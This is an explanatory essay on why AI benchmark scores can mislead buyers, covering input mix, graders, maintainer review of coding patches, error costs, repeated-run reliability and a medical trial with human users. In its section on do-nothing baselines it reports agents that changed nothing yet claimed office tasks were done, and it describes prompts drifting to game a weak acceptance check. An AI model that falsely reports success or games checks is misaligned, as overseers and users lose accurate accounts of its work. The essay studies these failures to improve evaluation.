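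Without a success rate for a kind of request missing from the test, the owner can only set limits on the overall rate. Suppose the assistant scores 90% on a test without photographs, and 15% of real requests include one. Its overall success rate is 0.85 × 90, or 76.5%, if it fails all of those requests, and 91.5% if it handles them all correctly. Comparisons between assistants are even less certain. An assistant that leads another by five points on the test is certain to lead overall only if the missing kind makes up less than about 5% of real requests.

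Running the test more often doesn't help either. HumanEval's problems leave a gap covering 16.5% of its difficulty scale. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that a model's improvement within such a gap can remain undetectable however many times evaluators repeat the benchmark.

Customer-service benchmarks have similar gaps. By the measure used in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), the airline tasks in τ³-Bench challenged only 31% to 46% of the items in the policy that the agent has to follow. A shop could make the same mistake if it tested its rule for cracked goods 50 times but never tested its rule for perishables.

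A test can also leave out whole stages of a job. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue that a test for government work should cover the entire process in realistic proportions. They cite studies of failed government algorithms, including the Dutch benefits system, that criticise too much emphasis on the decision itself and too little on the steps before and after it. For the shop, those steps include finding the right order and telling the customer when the money will arrive.

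### How much rankings move

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that the mix of inputs affects rankings. It combined 54 benchmarks, labelled each question by subject and required skill, and tested 15 open-weight models. About 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5%) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Some of those models were probably almost tied, so chance may explain part of the count.

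The researchers also drew many sets of 1,000 English questions using four mixes, two of which copied existing tests. A typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points across the mixes. They then assembled a set for a hypothetical legal chatbot, and the top two models on a general set swapped places on the legal one. The legal set differed in more than subject, though, because it also required reasoning and free-form answers.

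A competition at the CODS 2025 data science conference produced a more dramatic result, but it is weaker evidence about the mix of inputs. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams built agents to answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults a chiller's sensors can detect. All teams used Llama-3-70B. In the planning track, they changed the prompts and code that produce a plan, and in the execution track they changed the code that carries it out. They saw their scores on 11 public scenarios, but not the questions. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios.

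The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 teams in planning, but −0.13 across 13 teams in execution. The public leader in execution fell from 8 correct scenarios to 5 on the hidden scenarios, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7.

These samples are tiny. The 95% interval for the execution result runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderately positive or strongly negative. The 13 teams had only five different public scores between them. With 11 scenarios, chance typically moves a 55% success rate by 15 points. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance affected each team independently, two such tests would have an expected correlation of only 10²/(10² + 15²), or about 0.3, even if both used the same mix of inputs.

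The mix also hardly changed. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues describe the hidden scenarios as covering unseen types of equipment, but in their own list these scenarios fall into the same five categories in the same proportions, and most are about chillers. In one public scenario, the task is to find a machine's events in June 2020, and in its hidden partner, the task is to find those in the first week of that month. The competition therefore shows that a ranking from a very short test may not last, which is a different problem from having the wrong mix. Selecting each team's best public entry probably made the ranking less reliable, since some of those entries scored well by luck.

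Patel and colleagues cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between agent benchmarks, taken from Bandel and colleagues. These correlations can't isolate the effect of the mix of inputs either, because the benchmarks also differ in their tools and graders.

### What people ask and what benchmarks contain

Researchers can use recorded conversations to compare a benchmark's inputs with real ones. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) started with more than 6,000 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept the first request from each session and removed those that didn't ask for a software task, which left 718. A language model then classified the information in these requests and in 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

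In 88% of the real requests, the developer described only the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problems were that sparse. The rest also included details such as the desired behaviour or steps to reproduce a fault.

Reweighting the benchmark to match would make the score noisy, because about 86 of the 1,229 problems (7%) would then account for 88% of it. Chance alone would typically move the result by about five points. Kim and colleagues instead rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, without changing the required repairs. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models run in one harness.

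MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. This change is less certain than the overall drop, because only 1.7 points separated second place from fifth on the original tasks. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and Qwen3.7 Plus, but their published success rates give a shift of only 1.5 points. First place and the bottom three places did not change.

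The experiment also shows which differences between the test and the job matter. Casual wording had no detectable effect. Leaving out the desired behaviour reduced success on bug fixes by 8 points, while leaving out the software environment and the steps to reproduce the fault made little difference. Similarly, a refund test may still predict performance on the job if its messages have tidier spelling than real customers' messages, but perhaps not if they always state whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement.

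Kim and colleagues tested none of the strongest models of the time. Their agents also had to work from a single message, whereas a deployed agent can ask what the developer wants. The real loss may therefore be smaller.

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 recorded questions from chatbot users with about 3,100 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark based on graduate textbooks. They had a language model label each question's topic, purpose and the form of answer it called for. The share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users' questions. Users often asked about climate policy and the move to cleaner energy, which the benchmark almost entirely left out. Requests for facts made up 60% of the benchmark, about 40 percentage points more than their share of users'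 questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing.

This mismatch is fine in a test of graduate climate science, but it becomes a problem when somebody uses the score to choose a chatbot for the public. Liu and colleagues showed that the content differs, but they did not test whether this difference would change the models' ranking.

Recorded use may not be representative either. About half of the climate questions came from two public chat collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that 5.2% of WildChat conversations were about data analysis, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations. Even a test sampled from live traffic can lose the original mix if later steps filter the tasks. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark made from real agent sessions that keeps only tasks for which someone can write an automatic check. A shop that did the same would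 keep the requests with one correct refund amount and lose the complaints that need judgement.

### Ranking by predictive validity

Patel and colleagues, who want leaderboards to reward systems whose rank holds up on new tasks, would check this in three ways. One is to set aside a random part of the benchmark and compare the rankings on the two parts. Another is to rank systems on all types of equipment except one, then test them on the type left out. The last is to change the wording of requests, the names of machines or the dates, or to add irrelevant details. Their suggested score for a system is:

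α × average score − β × variation in rank across the checks − γ × spread of scores across scenarios

They have not settled the weights α, β and γ, and have not yet run the full study. They have, however, said that they will publish their position as refuted if a controlled experiment fails to meet these conditions:

- The rank correlation between original and new tasks is below 0.85 in at least two of the three checks.
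- In at least 10% of random splits, systems from the original top three fall out of the top five.
- Systems with higher average scores also tend to vary more on new tasks, with a correlation above 0.2.
- The top ten under the new score and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, measured as the number of systems on both lists divided by the number on either.

Stating these conditions in advance is good practice, but some are easy to meet. Two top-ten lists that differ by one system share 9 of the 11 names that appear on either list, an overlap of 0.82, so one substitution is enough to meet the last condition. On short tests, chance alone can also push a rank correlation below 0.85, as the CODS results illustrate. A low correlation supports the proposal only if it is clearly lower than the correlation between two equally long tests with the same mix.

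The proposal may also penalise the system a buyer needs. A specialist's rank varies across kinds of task, and the second term penalises that variation even if all the buyer's tasks are in the system's specialty. Stability is useful when the buyer doesn't know what requests will arrive, but a buyer who does know can weight the kinds of task herself. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that all their checks use one industrial benchmark, and that they have no data connecting its rankings to results in deployed systems.

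### Would a broad enough benchmark cover every job?

Even a benchmark that included every kind of request would calculate its average from one set of proportions. A shop where 80% of requests are simple should choose system A, and a shop where 40% are simple should choose system B, so no single ranking can be right for both, however many questions the benchmark has.

A more promising version would publish separate results for each kind of input and let buyers supply each kind's share of their own inputs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes weighting MMLU subject scores by how often each subject comes up in a deployment, and reporting the worst subjects separately. Separate results require many questions of each kind. With 50 policy exceptions per system, chance typically moves the measured gap between A and B on exceptions by about nine points, nearly half of the true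 20-point gap.

The categories must also mean the same thing in the benchmark and in the job. "Policy exceptions" might mostly involve perishables at one shop and faulty electronics at another, and success on the first is weak evidence of success on the second. A public benchmark can keep adding typical policies, but it won't contain the exception that a particular shop added last week.

Existing benchmarks are far from covering all real-world work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government list of occupations and their tasks. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work domains in their classification, and the broadest single benchmarks covered 47.8%. Tasks clustered in computing and mathematics, and only 0.3% involved legal work. These figures overstate coverage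 because one matching task can make a category count as covered.

A broad benchmark is useful to a buyer when the candidate models are far apart. If one model is better at every kind of request in the benchmark, the exact mix of requests doesn't matter, and the owner has good reason to expect that model to be better at her requests too. When the candidates are as close as A and B, she needs to know what share of her requests are simple, and she can only get that from the shop's records.

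## When passing the test differs from doing the job

Even if the owner tests the assistant her customers use, on requests in the proportions her records show, the score depends on what the grader counts as a success. A grader can pass work that doesn't meet the standard of the job, or fail work that does. Some of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from software, because coding benchmarks use automatic tests, while the projects their tasks come from have people who decide which code is good enough to keep.

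### Patches that pass the tests

The maintainers of an open-source project review each patch (a proposed code change) and decide whether to merge it. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch only has to pass the hidden tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, investigated how many of the passing patches maintainers would have merged.

The study recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and the researchers asked them for the main reason for each rejection.

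Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on somewhat under 60% of tasks, while maintainers would have accepted a little over 20%, or about a third after the adjustment. So even after the adjustment, about four in ten of the passing patches would not have been good enough, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

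These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. That seems close to the truth, because the maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found a valid repair for only one task.

The adjustment is less certain. A rate of 68% from 47 patches has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which the standard error of 2.7 does not include. The gap would be about 17 points if the true rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and widened the gap. A substantial gap remains in all these cases, but the study cannot support a figure as precise as 24.2.

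### Why maintainers said no

Some rejections were about code quality, for example when a patch was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others were about more serious faults that the hidden tests had missed, where the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

Strict reviewing also doesn't fully explain the gap. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

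Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 produced nearly the same number of patches that passed the tests, 60 and 61, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of passing patches rose from 51 to 60, yet the share that maintainers accepted hardly changed. On many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests, the later one passed them and failed only on code quality.

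Each model in the study had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, so it does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do. METR also made patches easier to accept by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would normally count against a patch. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they would usually have, and all the patches came from one harness and one benchmark.

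The study does not show conclusively whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Among models that had the top score when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was toward a smaller gap.

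METR says that benchmarks are still informative and useful for comparing models. It objects to reading a 60% score as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. The shop's owner would make a similar mistake if she took the share of refund conversations with a correct final message as the share of customers who got the right refund.

### Graders with a maintainer's standards

The newest model in the maintainer study came out in September 2025. For later models, the closest evidence comes from a benchmark of what maintainers would merge, built by the company that sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

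Some criteria are blockers. A maintainer would refuse a patch that violates one, and the patch scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower the score. Besides running ordinary tests, the graders check that a patch changes no more code than it needs to. They also run the model's own tests on the old, faulty code. Those tests must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.

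One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output passes. But if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line, so the maintainers made this a blocker.

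Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks in June 2026 and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria require thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. The eight models with results on both versions were within 11 points of each other on the old one and 28 points apart on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The stricter standard may explain only part of these changes, because the tasks changed too.

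These results show that strong new models still fail many demanding criteria, but they don't show whether the gap in the maintainer study has closed. No maintainer reviewed the patches, and a weighted score on deliberately hard tasks doesn't measure how often maintainers would merge them. The standard may even be higher than the one projects apply in practice, since the reference solution in 80% of the new version's tasks differs from the code the project had merged.

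Records of real merges are closer to the job, but they are an imperfect measure of a patch's quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes that five coding agents had submitted to real projects. Maintainers merged many of them, but a substantial share stayed open or were closed without a merge. Some went unmerged because tests failed or the fix was incomplete, and others because of workflow or timing, so an unmerged patch isn't necessarily a bad one.

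A merged patch isn't necessarily a good one either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to fix performance problems. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked. The sample is small, but it shows that human approval, like an automatic pass, can be poor evidence of success if nobody measures what the patch was supposed to improve.

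### Accepted, but not shown to work

A team that builds its own eval also faces this problem. Grynets and colleagues found it in a test they had made for one of their company's jobs, moving programs from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. Their agent translates one unit at a time, such as a table or a procedure, and accepts a translation if it passes every check available to the agent. To test how reliable these checks were, the researchers ran 216 original units on a real Oracle database and compared the results with those of the translations.

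They counted a unit as demonstrably correct if the agent had accepted it and nothing in Oracle's output or errors contradicted the translation, or if the agent had marked it as failed although it only raised the same error as Oracle. They did this for two full runs, the second with a newer prompt and some repairs to the test.

| | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the agent | 93 | 114 |
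| Accepted, but wrong or impossible to verify | 9 | 25 |
| Marked as failed, but matching Oracle's own error | 14 | 19 |
| Demonstrably correct | 98 | 108 |

The third row follows from the other three by subtraction. In the later run, 114 − 25 + 19 = 108.

The agent's own count rose by 21 units between the runs, but the number of demonstrably correct units rose by only 10. In one unit that the agent had wrongly accepted, a comparison of two collections returned "not equal" where Oracle returns "equal". Another changed a row that Oracle does not change. Both ran without an error message.

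The totals for the later run, 114 and 108, are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent's verdict was wrong or impossible to confirm for 25 accepted units and 19 failed ones, or 44 of the 216. This might not matter to a manager who only wants a rough success rate, but a programmer who uses the verdicts to choose which units to repair would leave up to 25 faulty ones in place and waste time on 19 good ones.

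Of the 216 units, 108 were "demonstrably correct", and the researchers confirmed translation errors in 56. The remaining 52 include nine that the agent never attempted and 23 that the test could not check, so not every unit outside the first 108 was translated wrongly. A "demonstrably correct" translation may also still fail on inputs nobody tried.

The study had been counting a translation as good if PostgreSQL accepted it. But PostgreSQL can store a function without looking up the tables and other functions it mentions, so a function that reads from a nonexistent table still installs without an error. About 78% of the "ok" verdicts were therefore no evidence that the translation was good.

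Those verdicts also distorted a comparison between the agent's translations and ones written by people. The agent's load rate was about six percentage points lower, a difference that looked overwhelmingly significant. Among only the verdicts for which PostgreSQL had resolved the references, the gap was 0.45 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.39).

In a larger run on 1,448 short pieces of code, the agent accepted 91.9% of tasks. But it had installed or executed only 284 of them in PostgreSQL, because most pieces came without the tables they needed. The 91.9% is the share of tasks that passed the available checks, and it is nearly useless for predicting how many translations would run.

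### Scoring a system that does nothing

Before they trust any measure, Grynets and colleagues now use it to score a system that does nothing. For a database migration, that means submitting an empty translation. When they tried this, the empty translation outscored their agent on every headline measure they had published.

One of those measures was the average similarity between the outputs of the original program and its translation. Two empty outputs are identical, so they get full marks. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 units, so a migration that printed nothing would score at least 55% on them. The agent did not exactly reproduce any non-empty result on these units until the fifth revision of its prompt.

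The researchers therefore made it a rule that a measure can serve as a headline only if a working system beats the empty one by a clear margin. The rule matters even more when a team uses the score to improve its prompt, because the prompt will drift towards whatever raises the score. If the target is acceptance by PostgreSQL, a prompt can score well by getting the model to wrap statements in function bodies, where nothing checks them. This was the difference between two of the researchers' early prompts.

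The shop can run the same check in an afternoon. If 300 of its 1,000 test requests are invalid and should be refused, an assistant that never pays anyone gets 100% on "no money wrongly paid out" and 30% on "the right refund is in the database". An assistant that pays every claim in full is also worth trying, and would get up to 70% on the second measure. If the real assistant scores 75%, the owner should compare that with 70%, not with zero. The 25% that a model gets on MMLU by guessing is the same kind of baseline.

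This minimal check can expose a measure that rewards doing nothing, but it would not have caught the 25 doubtful translations the agent accepted, because an empty translation contains no wrong comparisons or misdirected updates.

Some systems also do nothing and report success. In another of the team's experiments, agents handled 49 simulated office tasks with access to tickets, shared documents and email. Every run with GPT-4o ended normally with a final answer. In 27 of them the agent had changed nothing, and in 14 of those it still reported that the work was done. GPT-5.5 changed nothing in 28 runs but made such a claim in only two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, though it created 13 document pages nobody had asked for.

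These figures are too rough to rank the models, because each model ran once, the rule for spotting false claims can over-count, and 15 of the tasks needed an email address that no tool could supply. But the counts show that a grader reading only the last message would score GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 very differently from one that checks the tickets and documents, where the two models achieved about equally little.

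### Failing a test by finding a better answer

A grader can also reject good work. Anthropic gives an example from the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. In a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The attempt counted as a failure because the result did not match the expected one, although Anthropic considered the solution better for the customer.

Whether the grader was wrong depends on whose standard applies. The customer got what she wanted within the written rules. An airline might be pleased that its agent found a permitted way to help her, or it might say the rule was meant to prevent this and close the loophole. The shop's owner would face the same choice if her assistant found that a customer could get around the ban on returning sale items by exchanging the kettle and then returning the replacement. The owner would have to decide what the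 policy is for before grading the attempt.

This kind of failure should become more common as models improve, because a grader with one expected result accepts only solutions that its author thought of. Lu and colleagues' benchmark deals with a mild form of the problem. When a patch is sound but uses a different function name from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit the patch. Lu and colleagues also write a valid alternative solution for each task and check that it passes. Both steps help when there are several ways to reach an agreed goal, but not when people disagree about the goal, as the airline and its customer might.

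### What errors cost

Even a grader that is always right misses how much each failure costs if it only counts passes and failures. Suppose a shop uses two assistants, A and B, to handle refund requests. Out of every 1,000 requests, A gets 920 right and makes 80 wrong payments. B gets 880 right, hands 110 uncertain cases to staff, and makes 10 wrong payments. A wrong payment costs the shop $60 on average, and a request that staff handle costs $6.

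| Per 1,000 requests | Assistant A | Assistant B | Staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without help | 920 | 880 | 0 |
| Handed to staff, at $6 | 0 | 110 | 1,000 |
| Wrong payments, at $60 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of errors and handovers | $4,800 | $1,260 | $6,000 |

A is more accurate, at 92% against 88%, but costs the shop almost four times as much. Accuracy would rank the two correctly only if every failure cost about the same, and here a wrong payment costs ten times as much as a handover.

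The prices are guesses, so it helps to know how wrong they can be before A becomes cheaper. If a wrong payment costs c dollars, A costs 80c and B costs 660 + 10c. The two are equal when 70c = 660, or c is about $9.40, and B is cheaper if a wrong payment costs more than that. If a wrong payment costs $60, A is cheaper only if a handover costs more than about $38.

The last column of the table shows the do-nothing check in dollars, using an assistant that hands every request to staff. This assistant never makes a wrong payment, assuming that the staff don't either. If the shop's eval counted handovers as successes, it would score 100% and B would score 99%. The handovers cost $6,000 at $6 each, so both real assistants are worth having. But A would no longer save money compared with having no assistant if a wrong payment cost more than $75.

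The size of errors matters as well as their number. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Codex 5.2 received the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition 20 times and wrote a new script each time. Each script had to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 simulated datasets for which the researchers knew the true answer. Seventeen scripts ran, so a grader that only checks for crashes would give a score of 85%. Of these, eight had typical errors comparable to those of mid-ranking expert teams in the original competition, but five were far off. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome already counts as large, yet the typical errors of these five scripts ranged from about three standard deviations to more than 100 billion for the worst two.

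The study is good evidence that results counted as "ran successfully" can range from useful to absurd. It is weaker evidence for its broader claim that the model is less reliable than human experts. The study compared 20 scripts, all from one model and one prompt, with one entry from each of nine expert teams. An expert team discards its bad drafts before submitting, while the model's bad drafts all stayed in the sample. The model also had no harness that could have caught a script that crashed.

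The largest error isn't always the most harmful, either. Anyone who reads an estimate of 100 billion standard deviations will throw it away, but an estimate that is off by one standard deviation might be used in a decision. Likewise, the shop's payment software would probably block a $40 million refund for a kettle, while a $40 refund to the wrong customer would go through. The harness's $100 limit on refunds caps the size of errors rather than their number, so it could save the shop a lot of money without changing the assistant's accuracy.

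### Speed and running costs

The same sum can include delays and computing bills. If B runs on a larger model that costs 10 cents per request and A's costs 2 cents, every 1,000 requests add $100 to B's total and $20 to A's. If B is also slower, and 20 more customers per 1,000 requests lose patience and phone the shop at $6 a call, that adds another $120 to B's total. B now costs $1,480 and A $4,820, so B's extra expense hardly changes the comparison. The two assistants now break even when a wrong payment costs about $12.30, up from about $9.40.

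In a job where errors do little harm, such as suggesting tags for products, the same 10 cents and the same delay could easily decide which model to use. So a ranking of models by "value for money" doesn't transfer from one job to another, even if the accuracy figures do. Anthropic recommends recording the time, tokens and cost of each task alongside the grades, which a team can do in the same test runs.

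A team can sometimes rule out a model without deciding how much accuracy to trade for speed. Grynets and colleagues ran three models 15 times each in a chatbot that answers questions from company documents, with an LLM judge scoring correctness from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.995 and took 11.6 seconds per answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.989 in 9.8 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 in 14 seconds. Gemini was both the slowest and the least accurate, so it would not be the best choice however the team weighed speed against accuracy. The choice between the other two depends on whether Terra's 0.006 lead in correctness is real, and that lead is smaller than the typical variation between runs of either model. Users would also wait 1.8 seconds longer for an answer from Terra.

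## Repeated runs and human users

Many benchmarks give a model one attempt at each task, without a human user. The shop's assistant will get nearly the same request hundreds of times, from customers who leave out details and misread its replies. A score from single attempts or from a test without people can mislead the owner, even if the test uses the right system, requests and grader.

### Succeeding every time

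Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep one that works, but not a system that issues refunds, where a failed first attempt may already have paid the wrong amount. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, proposed a stricter measure for such work called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

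The estimate works much as it does for pass@k. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, C(c, k) of the C(n, k) possible draws contain only successes, so for one task:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the assistant gets the kettle refund right in four of five attempts. Of the 10 possible pairs of attempts, 6 contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

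An ordinary success rate hides how consistent a system is. Here are two invented assistants with the same average:

| | Every task succeeds 75% of the time | Three quarters of tasks always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75% | 75% |
| pass@4 | 99.6% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 32% | 75% |

These are the two extremes. If the average success rate is m, pass^k can't be lower than m^k or higher than m.

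If each customer writes once, both assistants serve 75% of them correctly, so a pass^4 of 32% does not mean that 68% of customers get the wrong refund. Anthropic recommends pass^k for customer-facing agents, whose users expect a good result every time, but the owner still needs the ordinary success rate to work out what errors will cost her.

Pass^k adds information about how errors are distributed across tasks. If an assistant always fails on sale items and never on anything else, testing will reveal this and the shop can send sale items to staff. If an assistant instead fails a quarter of the time on every kind of request, the shop can't safely leave any of them to it, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. But random failures are easier to fix when a program can check whether a result is correct before any money moves, because trying again will usually work.

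### Whether reliability has kept up

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks with one attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some tasks correctly almost every time and others much less reliably.

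Later models seem to lose less of their score over repeated runs. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026), a study of how agents call tools, cites earlier work in which some models lost almost half their score by the fourth repeat. The newer models' scores also fell, but more slowly.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which left out the other 24 because an audit had found errors in them.

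If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Over five attempts, this is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The overall reliability score also covers how consistent the agent's steps and resource use are, how well it handles faulty tools and reworded requests, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. According to the study's companion site, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

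Part of this gap comes from the definition, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. In the tracker's table, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate succeeds on 80.0% and has an outcome consistency of 0.85. The consistency scores are close, even though a customer would find the first agent useless. Pass^k would show a large difference between them because it counts only consistent success. The consistency figures in the study's final version are better to use than those in its early preprint, whose formula gave a zero to any task without a unanimous result.

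Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because high capability ensures reliability only at 100% accuracy. Below that, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the table of invented assistants shows.

The objection has more support than this reply suggests, at least in some jobs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents traced failures in computer systems to their causes, with three runs per case. Replacing a model called Luna with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points. But the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose by at least 26 points. The stronger model mostly turned occasional successes into dependable ones. This is one pair of models on one kind of work, so it doesn't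 contradict the results on GAIA, but it rules out a general claim that better models are no more reliable.

A single run could mislead, as in Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses. With Luna, three runs of the same agent gave 62%, 69% and 76%.

Repeated runs can also help find errors when nobody has written down the right answers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. When a model chose the same tools in much the same order each time, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% when its choices varied. The shop could run new kinds of request several times on a copy of its database and have staff check those where the steps differ. Consistent steps don't guarantee a correct result, since about one in ten of the consistent results was still wrong.

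### A medical trial with the public

Customers vary more than a model's random choices do. The best-known evidence on what happens when ordinary people use a capable model comes from medicine. It matters to many people. In a 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

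The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

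| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. So a model that almost always recognised the problem didn't help people recognise it, and may have distracted them from better sources.

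In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the model was given the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 users left out necessary information at first, and only seven of them added more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

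An even larger loss came after the model mentioned a relevant condition, because many participants left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, only a slight improvement. The models gave participants several possibilities without enough help in choosing between them.

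The models' inconsistent advice made this worse. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One user's model correctly advised seeking emergency care, while the other's suggested lying down in a dark room.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Bean, Payne and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several scenarios where a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Across the scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely unrelated.

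The writer of an exam question has already chosen the relevant symptoms and described them in full, and the grader doesn't need to understand the answer or act on it. The exam therefore omits both steps at which the trial's participants lost information. However, this finding is limited to scenarios, and with only three models, the trial can't show whether exam scores would rank models correctly for public use.

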